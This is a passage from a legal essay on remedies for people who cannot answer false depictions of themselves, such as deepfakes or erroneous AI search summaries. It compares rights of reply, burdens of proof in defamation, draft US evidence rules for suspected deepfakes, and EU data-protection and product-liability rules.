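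A Munich court went further in 2026. Two companies sued Google because its AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, had linked them to an alleged fraud. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges held that the summary was a statement in its own right and that nothing in it warned readers that it was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

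The court record also shows why a single correction may not be enough. After the companies sent Google a formal legal warning, a new search on 10 February 2026 still produced a similar answer, according to PPC Land. A newspaper is done once it prints a retraction, but an AI company has to keep the falsehood from coming back in other words. Someone has to keep asking the question to check, which a prisoner cannot do from a cell. Once anyone has shown the company the false answer, it could run that test itself, as easily for a patient in a coma as for Wolf River.

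## Having the person's answer published

A right of reply obliges a publisher to carry the depicted person's own answer where the original statement appeared, even if the publisher still believes the story. A newspaper normally issues a correction only after accepting that the story was wrong. France introduced a right of reply in 1822, and many countries in Europe and Latin America followed. The right helps an absent person because nobody has to weigh the evidence before the answer is published, but somebody still has to write the answer, sign it and send it in time.

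### From request to printed reply

Suppose a French daily mistakes the fake video of the man in jail for a real one and reports that he confessed to his cellmate. Under Legifrance's *Loi du 29 juillet 1881 sur la liberté de la presse* (2018), the French press law as it stood in February 2018, anyone whom a newspaper names or makes identifiable may demand that it publish their reply, without showing that the report was false or did any harm. The man's reply may be as long as the article, with a minimum allowance of 50 lines and a maximum of 200.

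The newspaper must print the person's reply within three days of receiving it, free of charge, in the same place and type as the article. If the journalist adds new comments, the person may answer those too. If the newspaper refuses, the person can sue. The court must rule within ten days of the summons, and the editor risks a fine of €3,750. French judges accept some refusals, for instance when the reply breaks the law, harms a third party, insults the journalist or has nothing to do with the article.

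A request can also fail because of a mistake in its form. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a French dispute over an online article in which the judge found that the refusal was not clearly wrongful, because the request had not identified the disputed passages. A wife writing in a hurry for her jailed husband could easily make the same mistake.

### Germany, Spain and Brazil

Germany's right of reply covers statements of fact, and the person need not prove that the statement was false or that their reply is true. They can get an interim order to publish the reply from a judge without showing special urgency, and in most states no full trial follows. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted these rules in 1998, when it upheld an order that a magazine print a reply by Princess Caroline of Monaco on its front page. The court reasoned that the person needs to answer quickly and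 that establishing the truth takes too long.

A right of reply spares the man in jail the hardest task, which is proving that the video is fake. He can state that he never said those words and that the jail has held him alone since his arrest, without a forensic report or court finding. But a guilty person can use the same right. A guard shown beating a prisoner in a genuine video can demand space to deny it. German publishers may refuse an obviously untrue reply, and they may add factual remarks of their own. Many also tell readers that they must print replies whether true or not, which makes an honest reply less convincing. Still, a false reply does less damage than a wrongful removal, because the genuine video stays up.

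German law is much stricter about signatures. For online news, it requires the depicted person or their legal representative to sign the reply. A parent or a court-appointed guardian counts as a legal representative, but a lawyer or a sister does not. If a German news site had run the fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in his cell, his lawyers would have had to get a signed reply out of the Brooklyn jail.

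Spain's current law, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 2/1984, de 26 de marzo, reguladora del derecho de rectificación* (1984), lets a representative send the reply but allows only seven days from publication. The publisher then has three days to run it with similar prominence and without comment. If the publisher refuses, the person can go to court without a lawyer. The hearing takes place within seven days, and the judge rules that day or the next. Spanish courts have also held that a news site that quietly amends the article must still publish the person's own text.

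Brazil's Law 13.188 of 2015 gives people a right of reply to material that attacks their honour, privacy, reputation or image, even through an honest mistake. They have 60 days from publication to write to the outlet, and may sue if it doesn't publish their reply within seven days. Unusually, a spouse, child, parent or sibling may reply for someone who is out of the country. Relatives can therefore act at once for a Brazilian jailed abroad, but they need authorisation to act for one jailed in Brazil.

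| Law | Time to ask | Time to publish | Who may act for a living person | Who may reply after a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 months | 3 days | Someone the person has authorised | Heirs, spouse, universal legatees |
| Germany (online news) | Promptly, and within 3 months | Without delay | A legal representative only | Nobody, on the prevailing view |
| Spain, 1984 law | 7 days | 3 days | A representative | Heirs |
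| Spain, 2026 bill | 10 days, or 20 online | 3 days | A representative | Close relatives, heirs or a person the deceased named |
| Brazil | 60 days | 7 days | A legal representative, or close relatives if the person is abroad | Close relatives, if the death came after publication and within the 60 days |

### International rules

Article 14 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) gives anyone injured by inaccurate or offensive statements in a legally regulated medium a right of reply or correction. National law sets the details. In 1986, in response to a question from Costa Rica, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a country that had passed no such law still had to make the right effective. The United States signed the convention in 1977 but has never ratified it.

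The EU's audiovisual media directive is narrower. Article 28 requires a right of reply, or an equivalent remedy, for people whose reputation or other legitimate interests are harmed by incorrect facts asserted in a television programme, whereas the German rule is not limited to incorrect facts. A broadcaster may reject a request that is unjustified or would expose it to a lawsuit. The 2018 revision of the directive added duties for video-sharing platforms but did not extend the right of reply to them.

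In 2004, the Council of Europe recommended that its member states give people a right of reply to online as well as printed media. The recommendation is not binding, but one of its ideas suits late replies. If a publisher has granted a reply and keeps the disputed item in a public electronic archive, it should link the two, so that an employer who finds the old story a year later also finds the answer.

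These instruments were all written for media that have editors. The American Convention is limited to regulated media, the directive to television, and the recommendation to outlets that regularly publish edited information. None of them covers an anonymous account that posts a forged confession.

### Why an American newspaper can refuse

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* ran two editorials attacking Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the Florida House of Representatives. A 1913 Florida statute entitled candidates to a free reply, as conspicuous as the attack and no longer than the attack. The paper refused to print Tornillo's reply, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the statute.

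Tornillo's lawyers argued that a few owners controlled the news and that ordinary people could no longer respond by starting their own paper. The court took the argument seriously but held that the government may not enforce fairness by dictating what a newspaper prints. Making a paper carry a reply penalises it for the original article, since the reply costs money and takes space from other material. Editors might then avoid controversy. The court added that editors decide what goes into a paper, so the statute would have been invalid even if replies cost nothing.

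Five years earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result for radio. A preacher on a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had attacked the journalist Fred Cook, and the station refused Cook free time to reply. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the court upheld the regulator's rules, reasoning that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so licence holders could be made to share theirs.

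Under the rules in *Red Lion*, a station also had to notify a person within a week of an attack on their honesty or character, send them a script, tape or summary, and offer them time to reply. Such a rule would be very useful to an absent person, because the broadcaster has to contact them first. A federal appeals court ordered the regulator to drop the rule in 2000, and Congress probably could not revive it for social media, where frequencies are not scarce. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on *Tornillo* when it treated a platform's choices about its feed as protected expression.

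European human rights law has gone the other way. In 1989, the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint by a Spanish magazine, Ediciones Tiempo, which objected to having to print a reply without any check on its truth. The commission saw the reply as a guarantee of pluralism and noted that the magazine could still publish its own version. The argument in *Tornillo* is strong when the dispute is over an editorial, but weaker for an invented recording, where the reply concerns a plain fact and the paper has no opinion to defend. Two justices pointed out that the ruling did not decide whether a state may require a retraction once someone has proved a defamatory falsehood. Under American law, an absent person may therefore have to prove the falsehood first, whereas the German right of reply lets them do that later.

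### When the deadline passes first

The deadlines in the table run from publication, not from the day the person learns of the story. If a newspaper reports the fake video of the juror on the first of her 12 days in the hotel, Spain's current seven-day deadline passes while she is still there. The bill's ten-day deadline for print would also pass, but its 20-day deadline for online media would leave her about eight days after she came home. In France and Brazil she would have weeks left. Her sister, if authorized to act for her, could meet any of these deadlines except in Germany, where the juror could sign as soon as she came home.

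Prisoners have more trouble. They can authorise a lawyer from a cell, but only if they know about the story. A French prisoner who hears of it late may also have too little time to enforce his right of reply, because the deadlines for requesting a reply and for suing over a refusal run from the same day. If he sends his request in the last three days, the paper can wait until it is too late for him to sue. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, confirmed a three-month limit on lawsuits over refused replies, although the claimant argued that it would breach the right to go to court.

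France restarts the clock in one situation. Someone whom a newspaper named in connection with a prosecution gets another three months once an acquittal is final or an investigating judge dismisses the case. The man in jail could therefore answer the false confession two years later, after a court has cleared and freed him. He could not if a jury convicted him of the killing, even if the confession was plainly forged. The rule addresses a complaint that a member of the Assemblée nationale once made to the justice minister, that the press gives an acquittal a few lines at best. The minister pointed to another remedy, a judge's power to order publication of the decision dismissing the case.

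People who are unaware of a post get no such second chance, though French legislators considered one. In September 2023, *Amendement No 834* (Esquenet-Goxes, Balanant and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the three months for an online reply should start when the person knew, or should have known, of the post, with a limit of one year from posting. It gave the example of someone whom the account had blocked, as Babydoll Archi blocked Sanchi's family. The legislators withdrew the amendment. Under such a rule, Sanchi could still have replied only to posts from the last 12 of the roughly 50 months the account had been posting, compared with the last three under the ordinary rule. A one-year limit protects publishers from very old disputes, but it makes little sense for an account hidden from the person it depicts.

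Whether relatives can reply to a falsehood about a dead person depends on where the publisher is. In France, heirs and spouses may reply to a defamation of a dead person even if its author did not intend to hurt them. If a French newspaper had printed the image of Alex Pretti with a gun as genuine, his heirs would have had three months to demand a reply. In Brazil they could not have replied in his name, because relatives have that right only if the person dies after publication, and the image appeared after his death. The prevailing German view is that the right ends when the person dies, so relatives can reply only to statements that also concern them. That is hard to justify when German law protects the dignity of the dead for decades. French and Spanish heirs write in their own names, which avoids the problem that the Arizona judges found in the AI video of Christopher Pelkey.

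### Anonymous accounts and a hundred copies

Most fabrications start on social media, where a right of reply works only if the publisher can be found. French law partly solves this by letting amateurs who run an online service stay anonymous only if the hosting company knows who they are, and by requiring the company to pass on requests for a reply without delay. But a 2007 decree rules out this procedure where the nature of the service lets people comment directly on what concerns them. That is sensible for people who can type an answer under the post, but a prisoner cannot, and a comment from his relatives may go unseen among hundreds of others under a viral video.

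Spain proposes to put the duty on large accounts instead. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica reguladora del derecho de rectificación* (2026), a government bill that went to the lower house's Justice Committee in January 2026, covers anyone with at least 100,000 followers on one platform or 200,000 across all platforms. These users would have to display a way to contact them for a reply. They would then have three days to publish the reply beside the original post, and would have to label that post as rectified by the affected person, with a link to the reply. As under the 1984 law, a court would not decide who is telling the truth. The person must keep to the facts, and a judge may cut excess opinion instead of rejecting the whole reply.

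Babydoll Archi, with 1.4 million followers, would have been well over the threshold. So would the X account with more than 155,000 followers that joined the calls to boycott the *Minnesota Star Tribune* over its publisher's supposed part in killing Renee Good. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, objected to the threshold. Its *El número de seguidores para ser considerado un influencer* (2025) notes that Spanish audiovisual rules start at a million followers, and argues that the threshold should be the same in every law. If it were a million, the X account would not be covered. The lower figure seems better for replies, because publishing one takes little effort.

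Any threshold based on followers leaves a gap, however, because a post from a tiny account can reach millions. Suppose 100 accounts with 2,000 followers each copy the juror's video. Together they have as many followers as a single user with 200,000, but none of them has to carry her reply. The bill requires a reply on every channel where the item appeared, but the explanatory text suggests this means the platforms one publisher uses, not strangers' copies. Even if every copier had a duty to carry the reply, a sister making the requests for her would need about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. She should start with the copies that are gaining views fastest.

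An account under a false name could ignore the Spanish duty, because the person would not know whom to take to court. The bill gives platforms no role in publishing the reply when the user fails to. A platform could easily attach the reply itself, and the French rule on hosting companies is a possible starting point. It would make sense to require this only after the account misses its three-day deadline, so that platforms do not have to rule first on every dispute between users.

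Even in a well-run system, the reply can appear after most people have seen the post. If the sister sends her reply a day after the post and the account uses all three days, the answer appears at hour 96. If the post's views have a half-life of 12 hours, 0.4% of them are still to come by then. On YouTube, where the half-life is six days, 63% are. For news sites, the bill instead requires the reply to appear as a new item with similar prominence, so it can also reach readers who saw the original and moved on. Large accounts should also have to publish the reply as a new post, because otherwise most of their followers will never see it.

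### Does a denial spread the accusation?

Publishing the answer in a new post has a drawback, because the post also reaches people who never heard the accusation. Some laws make this worse by requiring the reply to identify what it answers. In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested how headlines affect readers' impressions of a person. An outright accusation did the most harm, and a question, such as whether the person had links to crime, did nearly as much. A headline denying the link did less harm but still left a somewhat worse impression than a neutral one.

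Newer research is more reassuring. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick ran three experiments with 1,718 participants to test whether a correction leads people to believe a false claim they had never heard before. After a week, people who had read only the correction believed the claim no more than people who had read nothing about it. However, these were general claims about the world. Someone who accepts a stranger's denial of murder may still feel some suspicion, so Wegner's older result is probably the better guide to accusations.

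Whether a reply helps on balance depends on who reads it. If p is the share of its readers who have already met the accusation, b the average benefit to the person's reputation among those readers, and c the average harm among the rest, a reply helps when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c/(b + c)

Suppose a reply does a quarter as much harm to a reader who hadn't heard the accusation as it does good with one who had. The reply then helps overall if more than 20% of its readers had already heard the accusation. A reply attached to the fake itself meets this condition, because everyone who reaches it has seen the fake. A front-page denial in a newspaper where 5% of readers had seen the video would do nearly five times as much harm as good. The rule of equal prominence prevents this mistake when the newspaper ran the story itself, but it doesn't help a representative who is tempted to hold a press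 conference about a video that few people have watched.

The wording of the answer matters too, because people remember a negation better when they can turn it into a positive description, as Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein found in 2004. "I was in the hotel all evening" gives the listener something to remember other than the accusation, which "I did not say that" does not. The French decree lets a request identify the disputed passage by its place in the article without reproducing it, so a reply to the forged confession can refer to "the statement in the third paragraph" and then give the man's true whereabouts.

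### A reply that can wait

Existing rights of reply have deadlines that only work for people who can answer soon. A better rule for absent people would start the deadline when they both know of the item and are able to reply. French law already does something similar after an acquittal, so the change would be less disruptive than publishers may fear. An online publisher can add a reply to an old article at almost no cost.

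A reply attached to the original would reach future readers but few past ones. The publisher or platform should therefore also send it to those who saw the original, as Avaaz proposed for corrections, if it can still identify them. The juror should be free to decline this. Some German courts refuse replies after several weeks, reasoning that readers no longer remember the story, and a notice arriving a year later could remind people of an accusation they had forgotten. She can judge better than the platform whether sending it is worth that risk.

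Until the person can answer, a representative can publish a holding statement, a short text in the representative's own name that explains the silence and gives only facts that can be checked. For the man in jail, the lawyer might write: "My client is in custody and has not seen this video. Jail records show that he has never had a cellmate." The lawyer should add nothing more. If a relative adds a detailed alibi, they may get a date wrong, and prosecutors could later use the mistake to discredit the man. The juror's sister should ask the court clerk before publishing anything, because the judge may have ordered that jurors remain anonymous.

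Few reply laws oblige a publisher to print a statement made on a person's behalf without their authorisation. Legislators could let a close relative or lawyer who proves the person's absence demand one, limited to perhaps 50 words and to facts with a source. The person's own reply would later replace it. Unlike a full reply, the statement should not use up the person's right of reply, because a relative might word it badly.

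If the person has no representative, the publisher can still post a notice reserving a visible place for their answer: "The person shown cannot respond at present. This space is reserved for their reply." The publisher can post this notice without deciding whether the video is false, because it would be equally true of a prisoner shown in a genuine video. Newspapers already do a weaker version of this when they write that somebody "could not be reached for comment", which can sound as if the person were avoiding the question.

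In 2007 experiments by Donald Ferrin, Peter Kim and colleagues, participants trusted people less if they declined to confirm or deny an accusation of dishonesty than if they denied it, because declining left the question of guilt open. A notice that gives an innocent reason for a person's silence should reduce this loss of trust, though the experiments did not test such a notice.

The notice can also reveal too much. Most people's hospital stays are private, and announcing that someone is away for 12 days could help a burglar. The notice should therefore leave out why the person cannot reply, unless the reason is already public, as an arrest often is, or a representative agrees to give it. For someone like Sanchi, whom nobody has managed to identify, the publisher can honestly say only that it has not contacted the person shown. If the person has died, the notice should invite the family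 to reply instead.

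## Who has to prove what under present law

A newspaper can print a reply without deciding who is right, but a judge must decide before awarding damages, often without the absent person's own account, which would usually be the most useful evidence. Courts' long-standing rules for missing evidence help absent people in some areas of law and defeat their claims in others.

### A letter in the post

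Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent at a new, higher rate, and can win only if her letter announcing the increase reached him. She has the burden of proof on that point, so she loses if the judge still can't tell at the end of the case whether the letter arrived. In most civil cases, proving a fact means showing that it is more likely true than not, so a judge who puts the chance at exactly 50% must rule against her.

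She also has a duty, called the burden of production, to offer some evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that the letter arrived, such as testimony from a neighbour who saw it on the doormat. This duty is easier to meet and comes earlier in the case. If she offers no evidence, the judge can reject her claim without hearing from the tenant.

A presumption can make the landlord's task easier. American courts generally presume that a correctly addressed and stamped letter reached its destination, so she can prove that she posted it instead of proving that it arrived. In federal civil cases a presumption normally shifts only the duty to produce evidence. Once the tenant testifies that nothing came, the landlord has to persuade the judge that the letter arrived. If the presumption shifted the burden of proof itself, as some do, the tenant would lose unless he persuaded the judge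 that the letter probably never arrived.

If the tenant was in a coma that month, he can't say what was delivered, and he will probably lose even under the weaker kind of presumption. A presumption helps absent people when it spares them from producing evidence, but it can hurt them when only they could produce the evidence against it.

The table shows who loses under seven rules if nobody can establish the truth.

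| Rule | Who loses if the truth stays unclear | Can it work without the person's testimony? |
|---|---|---|
| English defamation law | The publisher, unless it has another defence | Yes, while the person is alive |
| American defamation law, on matters of public concern | The depicted person | Only with records or other witnesses |
| Draft US rule on suspected deepfakes in court | The side offering the recording, once the other side has produced evidence of fabrication | Yes, with records or forensic evidence |
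| EU right to restrict disputed data | The company, until it has checked | Yes, through an authorised representative |
| EU right to have search results removed | The person asking | Yes, with documents |
| EU duty to check sensitive advertisements | The advertiser | Yes, and the person need not act at all |
| EU product liability | The claimant, unless a presumption applies | Yes, but it rarely covers this kind of harm |

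### Who must prove that a libel is false

In England, someone who sues for defamation must show that the defendant published the statement, that it refers to them, and that it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The court presumes the statement is false, and a defendant who says it is true must prove it. When David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, she and her publisher had to prove that he had distorted the evidence, and in 2000 they succeeded with the help of expert historians.

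If the man in jail sued in England over the forged confession, the person who posted it would have to prove that the man was the killer. He could win without giving evidence about the crime. A claimant in a coma could also win, through a "litigation friend", who conducts the case for a person without legal capacity. The litigation friend would still have to show serious harm, but that doesn't depend on the patient's memory. In the engineer Bruno Lachaux's case against several newspapers, the UK Supreme Court accepted in 2019 that a judge may infer serious harm from facts such as the gravity of the words and the number of readers. The view counts and comments that a representative saved on the first day can supply much of this evidence.

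The presumption has limits. A newspaper deceived by a fake may escape liability if it reasonably believed that publishing the story was in the public interest. The claim still ends when the person dies. If a jury convicts the man of the murder, English law treats the conviction as conclusive proof in a defamation case that he committed it, so he would find it very hard to sue over the forged confession.

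American law used to contain the same presumption. Maurice Hepps, whose company franchised a chain of shops, sued *The Philadelphia Inquirer* over articles that linked him to organised crime. Pennsylvania law required the newspaper to prove that the articles were true. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this requirement was unconstitutional. When a newspaper writes about a matter of public concern, even a private person must prove that the statement is false before recovering damages.

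Justice Sandra Day O'Connor admitted in the majority opinion that the rule would sometimes protect false statements that nobody could prove false, but she accepted this because publishers who feared having to prove everything might withhold true stories. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that a claimant may fail because time has passed, records have disappeared or no eyewitness exists, and that a malicious publisher could exploit this. He was describing ordinary claimants, but an absent person is likely to have all these problems at once.

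The two countries differ most when there is little evidence. If the hotel log contradicts the juror's video, it can prove the video false in either country. Otherwise, the main evidence is the juror's statement that the conversation never happened, which she can give when she comes home. A patient in a coma cannot give such a statement. A judge who thought the AI's claim equally likely to be true or false would find for an English patient on this point and against an American one.

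In *Hepps*, the court left open whether the rule covers defendants outside the media, although many lower courts now give other speakers the same protection as the press. States may presume falsity when the subject is purely private, as the fake life of Babydoll Archi arguably was. A private claimant in a case like *Hepps* must also prove that the publisher was at least careless, and public officials must prove that it knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. A claimant's absence matters less to proving fault, since the evidence of what a publisher knew is in its own emails, not in the claimant's memory.

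### Recordings offered in court

The forged confession could do more direct harm if prosecutors used it at the man's trial. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering a recording, the proponent, to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough, and the jury then decides whether the recording is genuine. Capra (2024), the law professor who drafts rules for the federal committee on evidence, described how a judge could admit a deepfake under this mild test, the jurors could also fail to detect it, and the trial could reach the wrong result. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three scholars at Florida State University argue that this arrangement assumes people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or can at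 least recognise when they can't. Experiments with viewers give little support for either assumption.

The present test has advantages for people who could not witness an event. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand, but police never found the device that made the recording. The Iowa Supreme Court held that her identification was enough to admit the video (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The defence had pointed to famous deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. A stricter test might have excluded the main proof of the crime. But a forger with photographs of the victim and the accused could copy all three details, so recognition is weaker evidence than it was.

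Former federal judge Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed a new Rule 901(c) for disputed recordings. The federal committee considered it in November 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). The challenger would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the recording. The party offering the recording would then have to show that its value as evidence outweighed the unfair harm it might do to the challenger.

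That balancing test has a weakness when the evidence is a confession. A genuine confession to murder is extremely valuable evidence, so a judge who weighs its value before deciding whether it is genuine may let in a probable fake. The committee's own draft, set out in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, avoids this by requiring the proponent to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must still first produce evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication, so merely calling a recording a deepfake does not trigger an inquiry.

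Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the confession is genuine. Under the present rule it can go to the jury, because a reasonable juror could believe it. Under the draft, if the man's lawyer has produced the jail records that show he never had a cellmate, the judge must exclude it. The prosecution normally couldn't get it admitted by having the supposed cellmate testify that he was there, because the committee's note treats a knowledgeable witness as insufficient at that stage.

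*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the case, but did not acknowledge the fabrication publicly in court until a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. It is not known whether the informant used AI. A jailed defendant accused by an informant has few ways to find out how such a recording was made.

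Someone other than the accused could meet the draft's threshold. Capra has proposed a list of eight kinds of evidence for the committee's note, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent facts that contradict the file. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern what a viewer can see or hear. A lawyer can collect most of the rest without the client's testimony, although a forensic expert may cost more than a court will pay for a poor defendant.

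The same list could hurt a prisoner who offers a genuine video. Suppose he sues a guard over a beating that another inmate filmed on a smuggled phone. The guards have seized the phone, and only a compressed copy sent to a relative remains. The missing original and the gap in custody would support the guard's claim that the video is fake. The prisoner would then have to prove that it is probably genuine. He would need witnesses or other footage, and the other inmates may be afraid to testify. A judge should give much less weight to a missing file when the side alleging fabrication is responsible for losing it.

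Furman's committee also addresses lawyers who try to make a jury distrust all recordings. It cites a case from Troy, New York, in which a judge set aside a defense verdict because the defendants' lawyer had argued without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". That precedent already protects a prisoner's genuine recording against baseless claims that it is fake, even if the draft is never adopted.

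### Fifteen judges and an unfinished rule

Rule 901(c) is not in force. Furman reported that in May 2026 the committee decided an amendment was not warranted "at least for now" because courts had seen few disputes about deepfakes. It chose to refine the draft and hold it ready. It had done much the same in 2025, when it declined to publish the rule for comment but kept it available for quick adoption, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*.

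A survey of federal judges strongly influenced the decision. Of the 931 who answered, 15 (1.6%) said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording before them as a deepfake, according to Brinsa. That low rate supports waiting, but judges could report only the fakes that somebody had noticed and challenged, and with a response rate of 45%, we don't know what the other judges had seen. Sanchi's case stayed invisible for four years for a similar reason. A defendant who is too ill to look at the evidence, or whose lawyer assumes that a recording is real, will not appear in such a survey either.

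On 15 October the committee heard from technical experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Her view strengthens the case for a rule that relies on records instead of detectors. But the committee seems less likely to act. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write evidence rules for AI.

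No state appears to have adopted an equivalent two-step rule. Several have done something narrower:

- In Louisiana, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 178* requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. An absent person benefits even if nobody objects, but the lawyer's duty doesn't change who must prove authenticity.
- Utah's Rule 707, which took effect on 6 March 2026 according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026), concerns machine-generated evidence that its proponent openly offers as such. It doesn't answer a claim that a supposedly ordinary recording is fake.
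- In New York, a bill on evidence that someone alleges generative AI fabricated went to the Senate's judiciary committee in March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *S 9390* (2026) records.
- California had not adopted matching changes when Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* appeared. A 2025 draft of a state bill, summarised by LegiPlex (2025), called for the courts' rule-making body to study the problem and develop any necessary rules by January 2027.

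Canada may move sooner on civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that draft rules would cover deepfakes, with a text expected in November. Canadian judges already have non-binding guidance, which Lee (2026) describes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Judges should decide a claim of fabrication on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because the technology exists nor dismissing it out of hand. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario case in the guidance, the judge rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

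### Restricting data while somebody checks it

Evidence rules apply only in court, and most fabrications never get there. The EU's data protection law gives people a remedy they can seek directly from a company. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, anyone who contests the accuracy of data about them can have the company restrict use of that data for as long as it needs to check it. The company may keep the data but may use it only in a few situations, such as with the person's consent, for a legal claim or to protect someone else's rights. It must tell the person before lifting the restriction.

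Article 18 doesn't require proof of the error before the restriction begins. If the company thinks a request is manifestly unfounded, it has to prove that. This reverses the usual burden of proof while the facts are unclear. After an American copyright counter-notice, by contrast, the disputed item goes back up unless the claimant sues. A prisoner's lawyer with written authority could invoke Article 18 without first getting the prisoner's statement about the disputed event.

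It is less obvious how a website should restrict a published item. The GDPR's preamble suggests making the data unavailable to users or temporarily removing it from the site. For a chatbot, the practical equivalent may be to block answers that mention the person, which has the drawbacks that Brian Hood's name illustrated. Restriction does little against a viral post with a half-life of 12 hours, because the company normally has a month, or 60 half-lives, to respond to a request. It is more useful against a search result or a chatbot answer, which a few new people may read every week for years.

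A right that requires so little evidence is easy to misuse. The guard in a genuine video could contest its accuracy and ask the platform to restrict it. The exception for protecting another person's rights should let the platform refuse while the prisoner still needs the video, and EU countries must also accommodate journalism and free expression. But a platform facing thousands of requests may not examine the exceptions carefully, and the uploader may not know about the dispute. The Article 18 right also ends when the person dies, because the GDPR doesn't protect the dead.

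### What Google may ask a person to prove

The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter standard for removing search results in *TU and RE v. Google* (2022). TU held posts in a group of investment companies, and RE was his partner. They asked Google to stop showing links to articles that criticised the group's investment model, and thumbnails showing them with luxury cars and a helicopter. Other publications had accused the website behind the articles of attacking companies and then offering to delete the attacks for money. Google refused, saying it could not tell whether the articles were accurate.

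Under the court's ruling, a person who asks Google to remove links must show that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and Google can't insist on a court judgment. If the evidence makes the error obvious, Google must remove the links. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself, and if the error isn't obvious, it may wait for a court to rule. But once it learns of a pending legal case about whether the information is accurate, it must add a warning to the search results.

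In 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to TU and RE. The court found that they had not shown the articles to be manifestly inaccurate, so Google could keep the links. But it ordered Google to remove the preview pictures because they were uninformative without the articles.

The ruling works fairly well for the juror. Her sister, with authority to act for her, could send Google the hotel log and ask it to remove a page that places the juror in a café during the trial. The ruling works less well for someone like Sanchi, whose fakes had no date. A patient's representative could argue that less evidence can reasonably be expected from someone in a coma, but the court did not say that absence lowers the standard. In these harder cases, the warning may be the most useful part of the ruling, because a representative can get one by starting proceedings, before proving anything.

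### Consent before publication

The EU ruling in *Russmedia* requires the publisher to check an item before anyone sees it. The case concerned a Romanian woman whom an advertisement falsely presented as offering sexual services. She won at first instance, but an appeal court treated the website as a mere host that was not responsible, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed on 2 December 2025, holding that an online marketplace shares responsibility under the GDPR for personal data in its users' advertisements.

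The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires the operator to identify, before publication, advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The operator must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can prove that the person described gave explicit consent, as LexBlog explains. The operator must also take measures against copying by other sites, and it can't rely on the immunity that usually protects hosts.

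This allocation of the burden of proof is the most favourable one in force for someone who cannot testify. The woman would not have needed to see the advertisement, send a notice or prove that she had never offered such services. The advertiser, who would know how any consent was given, would have had to produce it. Denmark's bill would similarly require anyone who shares a deepfake to prove consent, but normally only after a dispute had begun. A check before publication can also prevent anyone from seeing the material.

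It isn't clear how widely *Russmedia* applies. Conventus Law notes that the case may be limited to its facts, but sees little in the judgment to stop the reasoning from applying to ordinary posts on all platforms. Even if it does apply to them, it would not clearly cover the man in jail, because the GDPR deals with data about criminal offences in a separate article from the sensitive data at issue in *Russmedia*. It would be more likely to cover the edited hospital photograph of Arsen Ostrovsky, which implied something about his health.

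Extending the duty to social networks would also block genuine material about absent people. A bystander's video of a wounded protester contains health data and may reveal political opinions. An uploader required to produce the protester's consent could not get it if the protester was unconscious, and whoever injured the protester might benefit from the video being blocked. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the duty to advertisements and sexual material, where the public rarely needs to see an item before anyone has checked consent.

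### A defective chatbot

The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not show that the company was careless. Proving a defect in a model with billions of numerical settings could be nearly impossible, so the directive includes several presumptions in the claimant's favour.

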